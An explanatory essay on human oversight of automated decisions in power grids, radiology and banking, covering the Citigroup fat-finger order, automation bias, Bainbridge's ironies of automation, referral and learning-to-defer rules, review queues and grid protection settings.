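# Human oversight of automated decisions in energy grids, medicine and finance: who decides what, under which rules, and whether people catch machine errors

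## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

Human oversight of automated decisions means assigning people to watch what software does and giving them the means to correct or stop it. Grid operators, hospitals and financial firms all depend on it. The practice predates machine learning; people were already monitoring automatic controllers in power networks and chemical plants half a century ago. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which someone is assigned to monitor the system and step in when a risk appears. Under this definition, oversight is effective only to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe.

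"Human in the loop" is the best-known name for human oversight of automated decisions. People use it to mean several quite different things, so it helps to start with particular decisions.

A dispatcher at a transmission company, which runs the high-voltage grid, sees that one line will come close to its thermal limit tomorrow afternoon. If an overload persists, the line may disconnect. Software recommends joining the lines inside a substation in a different pattern so that the power takes other routes. The Dutch operator TenneT has a program that recommends such actions, described in *GridOptions Tool* by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues. Choosing a pattern is difficult because even a small test grid has a large number of them, as *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) points out. The dispatcher can accept or reject the recommendation.

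A radiologist opens a CT scan of a patient's head. A program has already highlighted a suspect region and estimated the probability that the brain is bleeding. The radiologist must quickly read the image and decide whether the program is right.

The third decision is a real one. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer meant to sell $58 million of shares, but typed the figure into the wrong field and created an order for $444 billion. A window full of warnings appeared. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) in which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined the firm £27.8 million, the trader did not notice the mistake and overrode every warning that a trader could override.

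### Three arrangements, often in one system

The dispatcher is *in the loop* because the machine cannot act on a case until a person approves it. With a human *on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Under *full automation*, nobody supervises the individual case, though people will have set the machine's limits beforehand. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, treat setting goals and limits as a fourth arrangement, "human in command", and assign it to crises that require political or ethical trade-offs. They also argue that infrastructure may need different arrangements for different functions at the same time.

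The Citigroup order passed through human-in-the-loop, fully automated and human-on-the-loop control within a quarter of an hour. The trader was in the loop when overridable warnings, and a final box showing a total of about $196 billion, held the order until he or she clicked. Hard blocks, which no trader could override, removed $248 billion with full automation. An algorithm then split what remained into small pieces and began selling them on a schedule meant to last the rest of the day. The trader and the monitoring desks were on the loop at this stage, since they could watch and cancel the sales. Further automatic controls suspended 242 of the orders, which staff on one of those desks had the authority to release. The trader cancelled everything at 09:10, fourteen minutes after placing the order, but the algorithm had already sold $1.4 billion of shares.

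Medicine also mixes the arrangements. In most organised European breast-screening programmes, radiologists read each mammogram twice, and *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* describes using software to sort the images into low and high risk before anyone reads them. More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, so a "rule-out" program could clear the safest-looking ones without a radiologist reading them. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* examines this kind of program. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes a prostate-scan system that rules out some cases, sends uncertain ones to manual review and lets users override it. Whether such a system has a human in the loop depends on which action is meant.

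The label also covers only whether a person gives permission, not whether that person has looked at anything. In the Citigroup case, a human was by definition in the loop throughout the step, but the window listed 711 alerts and showed 18 lines at a time. According to the Bank of England's *Final Notice* on the order, 65 of the alerts were hard blocks, which leaves 646 soft warnings that the trader could dismiss without scrolling down.

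### Stages and levels of automation

A designer can automate some parts of a decision and leave the rest to people. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four parts: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action, and carrying the action out. In the head-scan example, the machine captures the image and does a first analysis, while people choose the treatment and give it. TenneT's tool also proposes the action. Citigroup's selling algorithm worked mostly at the last two stages, choosing the timing and size of each sale and then making it.

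Each stage can be more or less automatic. In the model, the choice of action has ten levels of automation, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the person. At the lower levels, the computer lists options, narrows them to a few, or suggests one. At level five, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level six, it acts unless the person vetoes within a limited time. At higher levels, it acts first and informs the person afterwards, or only on request.

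The step from level five to level six is probably the most important on the scale, because it changes what happens when the person does nothing. If a dispatcher is absent or distracted, no switching takes place at level five, where the human is in the loop, but it goes ahead at level six, where the human is on the loop.

A person who chooses at the third stage depends on what the first two have supplied. The radiologist and the dispatcher are both "in the loop", but only the radiologist has independent evidence, because the original image can still be read without the program. The dispatcher cannot work out by hand how power would flow through a rearranged network, and so has to check the machine's proposal largely with the help of other machines.

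### Time, and two kinds of mistake

How much a person can contribute depends first on the *time budget*, which is the time between when a decision is needed and when it is too late to change. *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)* (Parisot, 2025) sorts the functions of the French grid by speed. Substation protection acts in milliseconds, automatic control of a local area of about ten substations takes seconds, and optimisation takes minutes to days. Nobody can approve an action that happens in milliseconds, but a dispatcher has hours to consider a switching plan for tomorrow.

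The time available to intervene also depends on which harm one wants to prevent. Citigroup's algorithm was spreading its sales over the day, so the trader had hours to stop at least part of the order. But a broad index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Preventing that fall would have required intervening in less than five minutes, and the order was cancelled after fourteen.

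Even with time to spare, people are prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. This leads to two kinds of mistake. An *error of omission* is failing to act because the machine gave no warning, as when a doctor orders a dangerous combination of drugs and doesn't notice because the prescribing software showed no alert. An *error of commission* is acting on a wrong machine output, as when a doctor cancels a suitable drug because of a false alert. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports both kinds among people working with faulty alerts, although correct alerts cut prescribing errors by more than half.

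The psychologist Linda Skitka produced both mistakes in a laboratory experiment, described in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students tracked a target, watched gauges and followed a map in a simulated cockpit, and about half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aided students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid could be wrong. They still missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, against 0.18 for the students without an aid, and they obeyed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. On average they thought the aid less reliable than it was, so blind faith does not explain these errors. The aided students did do better over the whole session. Students in a simulator are very different from operators in a control room, but *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010),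 a review of such studies, found the related habit of complacency in experts as well as novices, and reported that simple practice did not cure it.

The *catch rate* is how often a reviewer who sees a wrong machine output corrects it. A *false override* occurs when a reviewer changes a correct output to a wrong one, as when a radiologist dismisses a real bleed that the program had flagged. Reports of human review often include the catch rate but omit false overrides, and the catch rate alone is a poor measure of how well a reviewer does.

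Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a program reads 1,000 scans and gets 20 wrong, and a radiologist who checks them all corrects 10 of the 20. The catch rate is 50%. If the same radiologist also spoils 10 of the 980 correct readings, about 1%, the hospital ends with 20 errors, exactly as many as before. In general, if *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils, the error rate after review is

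*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

and review reduces the number of errors only when (1 − *e*)*f* is smaller than *ec*. The better the machine, the less room the reviewer has for false overrides. The sum treats all errors as equal, which they are not: a missed bleed is usually far worse than an unnecessary second look, so a hospital might sensibly accept many false alarms to avoid one miss. The catch rate has another blind spot. It counts only the outputs that reach a reviewer, so a cancer in a mammogram that software has already ruled out never enters the calculation.

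### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks, makes the best-known case against relying on a human backstop. It describes a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

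Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. After a long spell of monitoring, the experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. Operators also tend to have to take over when something is already wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

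Operators' knowledge also fades without use, because people more easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reports a worry that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Operators also need a current picture of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter or half an hour before their shift to build one, but an operator summoned by an alarm does not have that time.

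Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch on a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. Automatic alarms can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Bainbridge argues that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task" if the computer has the job because it decides faster and on more information than a person can. No person can check such decisions as the computer makes them, so the supervisor can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

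The paper proposes practical remedies, some of them expensive. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. A person may be able to handle a failure that leaves several minutes to respond, but one that leaves only seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. The most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

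This argument draws on other people's studies and includes no new measurements. It applies best where people rarely have to intervene, and Bainbridge grants that an operator who deals with frequent alarms gets plenty of practice. A radiologist who reads every scan is hardly just monitoring a machine. A rule-out program would remove the easy cases and leave the hard ones, which is a different loss from the one Bainbridge describes.

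The argument has returned with machine agents, software that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal instead of only giving advice. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of such agents erodes the abilities needed to oversee them, while the agents produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can review them. It is a position paper, and part of its evidence comes from users' own reports and early studies. But Bainbridge described the same mechanism, and its effect would be strongest with an agent that seldom fails.

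### What the person is there for

Catching errors, the purpose assumed so far, is often only part of the reason for keeping a person in the loop. Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase "human in the loop" to separate traditions. In aviation, the person prevents accidental harm; in the debate over autonomous weapons, the person authorises a grave act; and in machine learning, the person supplies feedback for training. Arguments about oversight go wrong when one side is thinking of preventing accidental harm and the other of authorising grave acts.

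Authorising is about responsibility. *Clinical AI in Radiology* defends human review partly because it keeps responsibility for the final reading with the radiologist. A hospital can achieve that even if the radiologist never changes an output, so the signature may not improve the reading. Gaube and colleagues warn that, at worst, people are responsible for preventing harm without the power to prevent it, while everyone else has an illusion of control. In the Citigroup case a person clicked "OK", yet the FCA penalised the firm, chiefly for missing blocks, badly set limits and weak monitoring.

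Another aim of oversight is respect for the person affected. Someone who is refused a bank loan may want a person to hear their circumstances, give reasons and be able to change the decision, even if the software is more accurate than any loan officer. Gaube and colleagues come close to this idea when they list unfair and degrading treatment among the risks of AI, alongside technical failure, and include fundamental rights among the things oversight should protect. But having a human present is not enough to ensure respect, especially if that person cannot change the result. A consistent program with a good appeals process might treat applicants with more respect than a tired clerk would.

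Once a program makes fewer errors than its reviewers, and they spoil more correct outputs than they fix wrong ones, review no longer makes sense as a way to catch errors in that task. It may still serve the aims of responsibility and respect, but these require different things of the reviewer. An accountable official needs real authority over the system, while an applicant needs someone with the time to listen. The importance of each aim also differs by sector. A loan officer owes the applicant an explanation, which catch rates don't measure, whereas a grid dispatcher choosing between two switching patterns owes individuals one only if the plan cuts off somebody's supply.

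## How is it decided which cases go to a person, and when?

When oversight is meant to catch errors, a firm needs to know which cases a person is likely to improve. A *referral rule* determines which cases the machine handles alone and which go to a person. Some rules use a single cut-off on a confidence score, while others take account of the queue or the reviewer's fatigue, but nearly all use the same comparison of expected gains and losses.

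### When a review pays

Suppose a bank's software approves or refuses payments, and the bank is deciding whether an analyst should check a particular decision. Let *p* be the probability that this decision is wrong. The analyst corrects a wrong decision with probability *d*, the catch rate, and wrongly overturns a correct one with probability *f*, the false override rate. An uncorrected error costs *L* and a false override costs *M*. From here on, *c* is the cost of the review itself, mainly the analyst's time.

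The review does good if the machine was wrong and the analyst corrects it, which is worth *pdL* on average. It does harm if the machine was right and the analyst overrules it, at an average cost of (1 − *p*)*fM*. So review pays when

*pdL* > (1 − *p*)*fM* + *c*

or, solving for *p*, when

*p* > (*fM* + *c*) / (*dL* + *fM*).

The right-hand side is the break-even error probability. It can differ enormously between two outputs of the same program. Suppose that missing a brain bleed is 50 times as costly as a false alarm, that a radiologist has *d* = 70% and *f* = 2%, and that reading is free. If the program calls a scan clear, an error is a missed bleed and a false override is only a false alarm, so review pays once the chance of error passes 0.06%. If the program reports a bleed, the two costs swap places and the break-even point rises to 59%. (A hospital will have somebody read that scan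 anyway, since it has a patient to treat.)

A hypothetical bank shows how much the choice of cases matters. Its software makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 1% of them wrong. The analysts' *review capacity*, the number of cases they can examine properly in a given time, is 500 a day. Again, *d* is 70% and *f* is 2%, all errors cost the same, and the analysts' time is free.

| Cases reviewed | Errors caught | Correct decisions spoiled | Errors at the end of the day |
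|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 500 at random | 3.5 | 9.9 | 106.4 |
| The riskiest 500, containing half the errors | 35 | 9 | 74 |
| All 10,000 | 70 | 198 | 228 |

Reviewing decisions at random makes the bank slightly worse off, and reviewing all of them more than doubles its errors. Review breaks even when a decision has about a 2.8% chance of being wrong (0.02/0.72). A random decision has a 1% chance, while the 500 with the highest risk scores average 10%. The risk score doesn't have to be very accurate, because review breaks even once those 500 contain about 14 of the 100 errors.

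The remaining 9,500 decisions contain 50 errors, a rate of about 0.5%, so having more analysts review them would do harm unless the score could pick out another risky group among them. Reviewing the riskiest 500 removes a net 26 errors, but once the analysts' time is counted, this is worthwhile only if a check costs less than about a twentieth as much as an error. Even random review would be worthwhile if the analysts' time were free and an uncorrected error cost more than 2.8 times as much as a false override.

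### Chow's rule

Engineers working on character recognition faced this problem long before machine learning was common. C. K. Chow published on it in 1957. In a 1970 paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, Chow analysed how many errors a machine avoids by declining to answer.

The machine calculates a probability for each possible label. If it answers, it should give the most likely label, and its chance of error is one minus that label's probability. Declining to answer carries a fixed penalty *c*, measured as a fraction of the penalty for an error. The machine should therefore decline whenever its chance of error is at least *c*. If some errors are worse than others, the expected loss replaces the chance of error, as in the general statement of the rule in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025).

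With two labels, the rule produces a band of uncertain cases that go to a person. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of *c* = 0.2. The machine labels a case positive if the probability of a positive is above 80%, labels it negative if the probability is below 20%, and hands over everything in between. Probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision, so the machine only has to determine which side of a cut-off a case falls on. Lowering *c*, the cost of review, widens the band. The band vanishes once *c* exceeds 0.5, because the more likely of two labels is wrong at most half the time.

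Chow's rule is the basic referral rule with a perfect reviewer. When *d* = 1, *f* = 0 and *L* = 1, the basic rule simplifies to *p* > *c*. The main weakness of Chow's rule is that it doesn't account for who receives the case.

### Learning to defer

In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed an alternative called "learning to defer". They imagine a program that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising the kind without pigment. Chow's rule would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the program should keep them and pass on more of the cases the doctor knows well. The same reasoning applies to fairness. If the doctor's decisions are biased against a group of patients, a less biased program should defer less often on that group.

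Madras and colleagues' method gives the program a third option, PASS, in addition to its two answers. Training minimises the sum of the program's loss on the cases it keeps and the doctor's loss on the cases it passes. They proved that this is equivalent to learning with a fixed penalty for each passed case, as in Chow's rule, when the doctor's loss is the same on every case. In practice the doctor's loss usually varies, partly because the doctor may have information that the program lacks, such as the result of a further test.

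Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that when all errors are equally bad, the best possible rule is for the program to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the program's own most likely answer. To train such a program, they add a "defer" output to the usual outputs, one for each label. Every training example includes the true answer and the expert's answer. Training always raises the output for the true answer, and raises "defer" only when the expert was right. When the trained program is used, it gives the label with the highest output, or passes the case to the expert if "defer" is highest.

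If the expert checks the machine's answer instead of starting afresh, this rule is the same as the basic one with equal losses and no review cost. The expert is then more likely than the machine to be right when *pd* > (1 − *p*)*f*. Learning to defer adds a way to estimate how good the person is at each kind of case.

Researchers disagree about whether to train the program and the referral rule together. Mozannar and Sontag argue for joint training, using an example in which the data contain two groups, the program is too simple to fit both, and the expert is perfect on the larger one. A program trained alone is fitted to both groups and probably fits neither, while one trained jointly is fitted to the smaller group and leaves the larger to the expert. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, object that a jointly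 trained program is weakest on the cases it is meant to hand over, which it still has to decide if the expert is away. This objection is serious for any system whose reviewers sometimes fail to answer in time.

### When reviewers are scarce

A rule that decides each case separately can send people more cases than they can review. If one analyst outperforms the software and every colleague on every case, learning to defer sends that analyst all the cases. Alves and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, therefore limit how many alerts each analyst gets from a batch, such as a day's worth, and assign the whole batch at once.

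Assigning cases jointly can give a different order from ranking them by the software's confidence. Suppose a firm has two alerts and one free analyst. On the first alert, the software has a 60% chance of being right and the analyst 90%. On the second, the chances are 50% and 65%. Chow's rule would send the analyst the second alert, because the software is less sure of it, but review adds 30 percentage points on the first and only 15 on the second. With limited capacity, the firm should rank cases by the expected gain from review and send them in that order until no analyst is free or the gain is no longer positive.

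Alves and colleagues tested this on a million synthetic bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent. One model raised alerts, a second estimated the chance of fraud in each alert, and a third estimated each analyst's chance of judging it correctly. A solver then looked for the best assignment within the limits. In one typical setting, a missed fraud was weighted 1 and a wrongly refused applicant 0.057. Weighted errors per 100 alerts came to 4.58 when the software decided every alert, 4.0 when alerts were shared at random among nine analysts and the software, 3.63 with an existing learning-to-defer method, and 3.4 with the new method. Across all settings, they report an average reduction of 8.4%.

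About half of the improvement over the software alone thus came from involving the analysts, and the other half from choosing who got which case. But the first half partly reflects the study's design, because the analysts were simulated and the researchers built each one to do better than simply refusing every flagged applicant. In the setting with the lowest penalty for false alarms and the fewest alerts, the method did no better than assigning cases at random.

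Capacity also varies by the hour. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month in 2023 and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month for each reviewer, according to Lykouris and Weng (2024) in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*. Platforms typically send a post to review if its harmfulness score falls between two fixed thresholds. In busy hours a backlog builds up, and in quiet hours reviewers have time to catch mistakes in posts that fall outside the thresholds but are never sent those posts. Lykouris and Weng instead send a post to review only if the loss this would avoid, over the period when people are likely to see the post, outweighs the delay it causes to other posts. They estimate the delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. They also point out that a middling score is a poor guide to which posts need review, because some kinds of post are clearly harmful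 or clearly harmless on average but vary a lot individually.

In effect, the review cost *c* rises with the backlog. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, calculate this rising cost for a language model that can refer questions to an expert. In their main experiments, a wrong answer costs 1, a review costs 0.25, and each case in the queue costs 0.03 per round. A question arrives every round, but the expert has only a 35% chance of finishing a review in any given round. With these costs, their formula never refers an answer that has more than about a 69% chance of being right, even when the queue is empty. This cut-off falls as the queue grows.

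Both of these studies assume that the expert is always right, so they leave out false overrides. Older methods learn from a fixed set of past decisions, which lets them avoid a practical problem that these two studies do address: a new system has to learn how reliable everyone is while it is already in use. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) extends this to learning which person is good at which kind of case while respecting long-run limits on staffing.

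### Alerts as a queue

The hypothetical bank can review 500 alerts a day, but it may still answer many of them late because they don't arrive at even intervals. Over a ten-hour day, it refers an average of 50 alerts an hour. If one analyst can handle 55 an hour and each alert must be answered within five minutes, most answers will be late.

Alerts come at random, so some minutes bring none and others bring several, and the analyst can't use idle minutes to review alerts that haven't arrived yet. The simplest model assumes independent random arrivals, one reviewer who takes cases in order, and review times that vary randomly around an average. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) uses this model as the starting point for radiology. The load, ρ, is the arrival rate divided by the capacity, here 50/55 or 91%. The probability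 that *n* cases are waiting or under review is (1 − ρ)ρⁿ, which gives an average of ρ/(1 − ρ), or 10 cases. By Little's law, the average number of cases present equals the arrival rate times the average time each one spends there. With 10 cases present and 50 arriving an hour, that time is a fifth of an hour, or 12 minutes, of which the review takes about one.

In this model, the share of cases that take longer than a time *t* is e^(−(μ − λ)*t*), where μ is the capacity and λ the arrival rate. For the five-minute deadline, a twelfth of an hour, this share is e^(−5/12), or about 66% of the alerts.

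At this load, a small rise in arrivals causes much longer delays. If arrivals go from 50 to 54 an hour, the average time to answer an alert rises from 12 minutes to an hour, and at 55 the queue grows without limit. To answer 95% of the original 50 alerts an hour within five minutes, a single analyst would need a capacity of about 86 an hour and would be idle two-fifths of the time. With two analysts sharing the queue, each working at the original speed, only about 2% of answers would be late, but each analyst would be idle more than half the time. Managers may see this idle time as waste, but the analysts need it to meet the deadline.

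The bank could also refer fewer cases. One analyst who can handle 55 alerts an hour can answer 95% of them in time if only about 19 arrive each hour, or 190 a day instead of 500. Whether this is worth doing depends on how many of the errors are among the 190 riskiest alerts.

### Who goes first

Reviewing urgent cases first shortens their wait but lengthens the wait for others, because it doesn't increase the number of cases reviewers can handle. If urgent cases take as long to review as the rest, the average wait across all cases stays the same.

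Radiology departments use software of this kind to move suspicious scans to the front. Thompson and colleagues, who worked at the US Food and Drug Administration, consider one radiologist who takes ten minutes per scan. A tenth of the patients have the disease, and the software catches 95% of them while clearing 89% of the healthy. At 80% load, the average wait without the software is 40 minutes. Working their basic model through with these inputs, flagged patients wait about 2 minutes and the others about 49. The sick patients whom the software misses are among those others, so the machine's errors wait longest. On average, a sick patient saves roughly 36 minutes at 80% load, against 3 minutes at 30%. (The paper itself gives about an hour and 2 minutes, but the first figure is more than the whole wait in this model.)

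Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, simulated brain imaging for different kinds of stroke in a department with several AI triage programs. Patients waited less if a program looked for their condition, but patients with an equally urgent condition that no program covered could wait substantially longer. Ranking the flagged conditions by urgency shortened waits for those ranked highest and lengthened them for those ranked lower. Waits also depend on whether a radiologist breaks off to read an urgent scan or finishes the current one first.

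Where there is a hard deadline, the bank should also remove expired alerts from the queue. With 50 alerts an hour and a capacity of 55, the analyst opens about 60% of them more than five minutes after they arrive, too late for a review to change anything. If the software withdraws every alert that has waited five minutes, the analyst spends no time on expired ones, and only about 12% go unopened.

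### When nobody answers

The system needs a default for cases that run out of time. It can proceed with the machine's output, hold the action until somebody answers, or pass control to a *fallback*, a safe state or simpler system that takes over. At the hypothetical bank, two-thirds of the referred cases would run out of time, so the default would determine the outcome of more cases than the analyst would.

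Proceeding leads to an average loss of *pL*. Referral selects cases with a high *p*, so this default applies the machine's answer to the decisions that the bank thought too risky to leave to the machine. In the example, if 66% of the riskiest 500 time out and go ahead, review removes about 9 errors on balance instead of 26. Proceeding may still be right where errors do little harm or are easy to reverse. Saketos and colleagues' model uses this default, letting the language model's answer stand whenever the queue is full. Lykouris and Weng's model does too, applying the machine's decision to keep or remove a post until a reviewer gets to it.

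Holding an action until a person approves it is the natural default when delay does little harm. An unusual payment, for example, can usually wait an hour. On a power grid, however, holding may be the more dangerous choice, because an overloaded line can disconnect before anyone approves a response. Levels five and six on Parasuraman and colleagues' scale differ in whether the system holds or acts by default.

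A fallback suits cases where proceeding and holding are both harmful. The bank might allow the payment up to a lower limit, or apply an older set of fixed rules. The fallback has to work without the analyst, and it needs time to act. If it takes one minute, the analyst has only four of the five minutes, and the share of late answers rises from 66% to 72%. Alves and colleagues' objection to joint training also applies most strongly here, because a program that has learned to leave difficult cases to people is a poor fallback for those cases.

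### Where the rules go wrong

Every version of the rule needs an estimate of *p*, and machines are often overconfident. Saketos and colleagues measured confidence by asking a language model the same question 20 times and counting how many answers agreed. On MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions, two small models were wrong 21% and 32% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed. A rule that treated the score as the probability of being correct would never refer those answers to a person, although both error rates are far above the 2.8% at which review became worthwhile for the bank. On these questions, such a rule incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as the team's best learning method. The smaller model's scores were close to accurate on a set of school-level mathematics problems, so accurate scores on one task are little evidence of accurate scores on another.

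Overconfidence is an old problem for Chow's rule, which relies on the machine's probability estimates being correct. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites Fumera and colleagues, who showed that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off and proposed separate thresholds for different classes.

A firm can correct the confidence scores by checking how often the machine is right at each level, but it finds out the right answer mainly for the cases it refers to a person. If the software wrongly gives high confidence to some kind of case, nobody reviews those cases any more and the mistake persists. Saketos and colleagues address this by making a pessimistic assumption about the machine's accuracy at any confidence level with few reviewed cases, so that more of those cases go to the expert. Lykouris and Weng reserve a place in the review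 queue for posts chosen mainly for what the system would learn from them.

The hypothetical bank could also send its analysts a random sample of unreferred decisions. The random-review row of the table shows that acting on the analysts' first opinion would introduce more errors than it corrected, so the sample is better used to measure the error rate, with a second check before anyone changes a decision. A rise in the error rate would take time to detect. At 50 cases a day, the bank should expect about 5 errors in the sample over 20 working days. If conditions changed and the error rate doubled, it would see about 10, which is barely enough to notice.

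The queue calculation is also less reliable when conditions change. The simple model assumes that alerts arrive independently, but a storm, a market fall or a software fault produces many at once. The Citigroup trader faced 711 alerts in a single window. The machine is also more likely to be wrong in new conditions, so *p* and the length of the queue may rise together.

The reviewer's accuracy also changes. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. If *f*, the share of correct decisions that the bank's analysts spoil, rises from 2% to 4%, the break-even point rises from 2.8% to 5.4%.

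Mou and colleagues built a program that tracks how often the expert has recently been right and refers fewer cases when accuracy drops. In a test that replayed real answers from three people who had labelled pictures, the program was 0.8 to 3.8 percentage points more accurate than a rule that ignored time, although the smallest gain could be due to chance. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that counts the cases a reviewer has handled and assumes that accuracy rises during a warm-up and then declines. It also keeps the reviewer's workload between a lower and an upper limit. This program beat existing methods, but the fatigue in the tests was simulated.

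Either approach gives the machine more cases when the reviewer is tired. That may reduce errors on an ordinary day, but it removes human attention when the workload is heaviest, and so perhaps when the machine most needs checking. Mou and colleagues acknowledge this risk and also note that a system which rarely refers cases can't detect when the reviewer has recovered, because it measures the reviewer's accuracy only on the cases it refers.

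Workload can also lower the catch rate without anyone noticing, so a short queue is weak evidence that review is working. *What's in a Queue?* (2026) reviews research which found that people usually work faster when they are busy, tire at very high loads, and rely more on an algorithm's advice. In the queue model, an analyst who speeds up from 55 cases an hour to 86 meets the deadline 95% of the time, and the manager sees the backlog disappear. But if the analyst speeds up by reading less carefully and *d* falls from 70% to 35%, review of the riskiest 500 cases catches 17.5 errors instead of 35 and still spoils 9 correct decisions.

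The catch rate probably also depends on how rare errors are. Bainbridge's point that people cannot keep watch for long when little happens suggests that an analyst who meets one error in a hundred cases will be less alert than one who meets one in ten. If so, a good referral rule both selects cases where review is worth more and gives reviewers enough errors to stay attentive. It would also mean that *d* can fall as the software improves, even if the reviewers and their workload stay the same. A bank that measures its analysts on a test where a third of the cases are wrong may therefore use too high a catch rate in the formula and refer too many cases.

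## How do grid operators divide work between people and software?

Grid operators divide work between people and software largely according to how much time there is to act. A short circuit may leave a tenth of a second, while a request to take a line out of service for repairs can arrive months ahead. Supply has to match demand at every moment, and any mismatch changes the frequency of the alternating current, which operators hold close to 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America and 50 in Europe.

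| Decision | Time budget | What goes in | What the software decides | What the operator may change | Who set the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relay | Milliseconds | Voltage and current at one end of a line | Whether to disconnect the line | Nothing during the fault; can reconnect the line later | Protection engineers |
| Automatic generation control | Seconds | Frequency and flows to neighbouring grids | Small changes in the output of some plants | Can take a plant off automatic control or suspend the program | Control engineers, within reliability standards |
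| Real-time dispatch | Minutes | Plants' offers, expected demand, line limits | The output of each running plant | Can correct the inputs or give a plant a direct order | Market designers and regulators; engineers for line limits |
| Day-ahead commitment | Hours | Offers, start-up costs, forecasts, planned outages | Which plants will run tomorrow | Can order extra plants to start | Market designers and regulators; planners for reserves |
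| Outage planning | Weeks to months | Requests to take equipment out of service | Usually nothing final; it runs studies and flags problems | Can approve, refuse, move or cancel the outage | Grid operators, in published procedures |

### Choosing the settings in advance

A distance relay, a common type on high-voltage lines, divides the voltage at its end of the line by the current to get the impedance. The impedance drops sharply in a short circuit, and it drops further when the fault is nearer. On a line with an impedance of 10 ohms from end to end, engineers would typically set the relay to act at once on readings below about 8 ohms, and after a fraction of a second on readings up to about 12. A fault halfway along the line gives a reading of 5 ohms, so the relay opens the circuit breaker, usually in less than a tenth of a second. The gap between 8 and 10 ohms allows for measurement error,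 which could otherwise make the relay disconnect this line because of a fault on the next one.

No operator takes part when a protective relay disconnects a line. People control the relay by choosing its settings, simulating faults to check that neighbouring relays act in the right order, feeding test currents into the device, and studying the recordings after it has acted. A bad setting can go unnoticed for years, until the wrong conditions occur. For example, a heavy current at low voltage can give the same reading as a distant fault, causing a relay to disconnect a healthy line when the grid needs it. This happened in the North American blackout of 2003. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes mandatory reliability standards for the United States and much of Canada, now restricts such settings. Under one criterion in its standard PRC-023, the relay must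 not trip at 150% of the highest current that the line can carry for four hours.

A language model is far too slow to act as a relay, but it could help choose relay settings. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research body funded largely by utilities, is trying this with a program called Raphson. In the version that EPRI (2026) presented, an engineer states an objective, and the program drafts a scope of work for the engineer to approve. It then sets up batches of simulations and writes a report for the engineer to review. In experiments with protection software, it screens a wide area for problems, tests every element of each relay that misoperates and tabulates the passes and failures. The design also includes an agent that can update relay settings. An engineer has days to check a proposed setting, so human review works better at this stage than during a fault. But the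 engineer may not learn of a mistake until a fault exposes it.

Grid companies also program emergency actions in advance. Under-frequency relays disconnect blocks of customers, step by step, if frequency falls too far. A *remedial action scheme* follows a rule such as "if this line trips while carrying more than 800 megawatts, disconnect that power station". NERC's standard PRC-012 requires the owner of a new scheme to submit it to the regional reliability coordinator for review before switching it on. Planners must re-evaluate each scheme at least every five years, and owners must test most schemes at least every six years.

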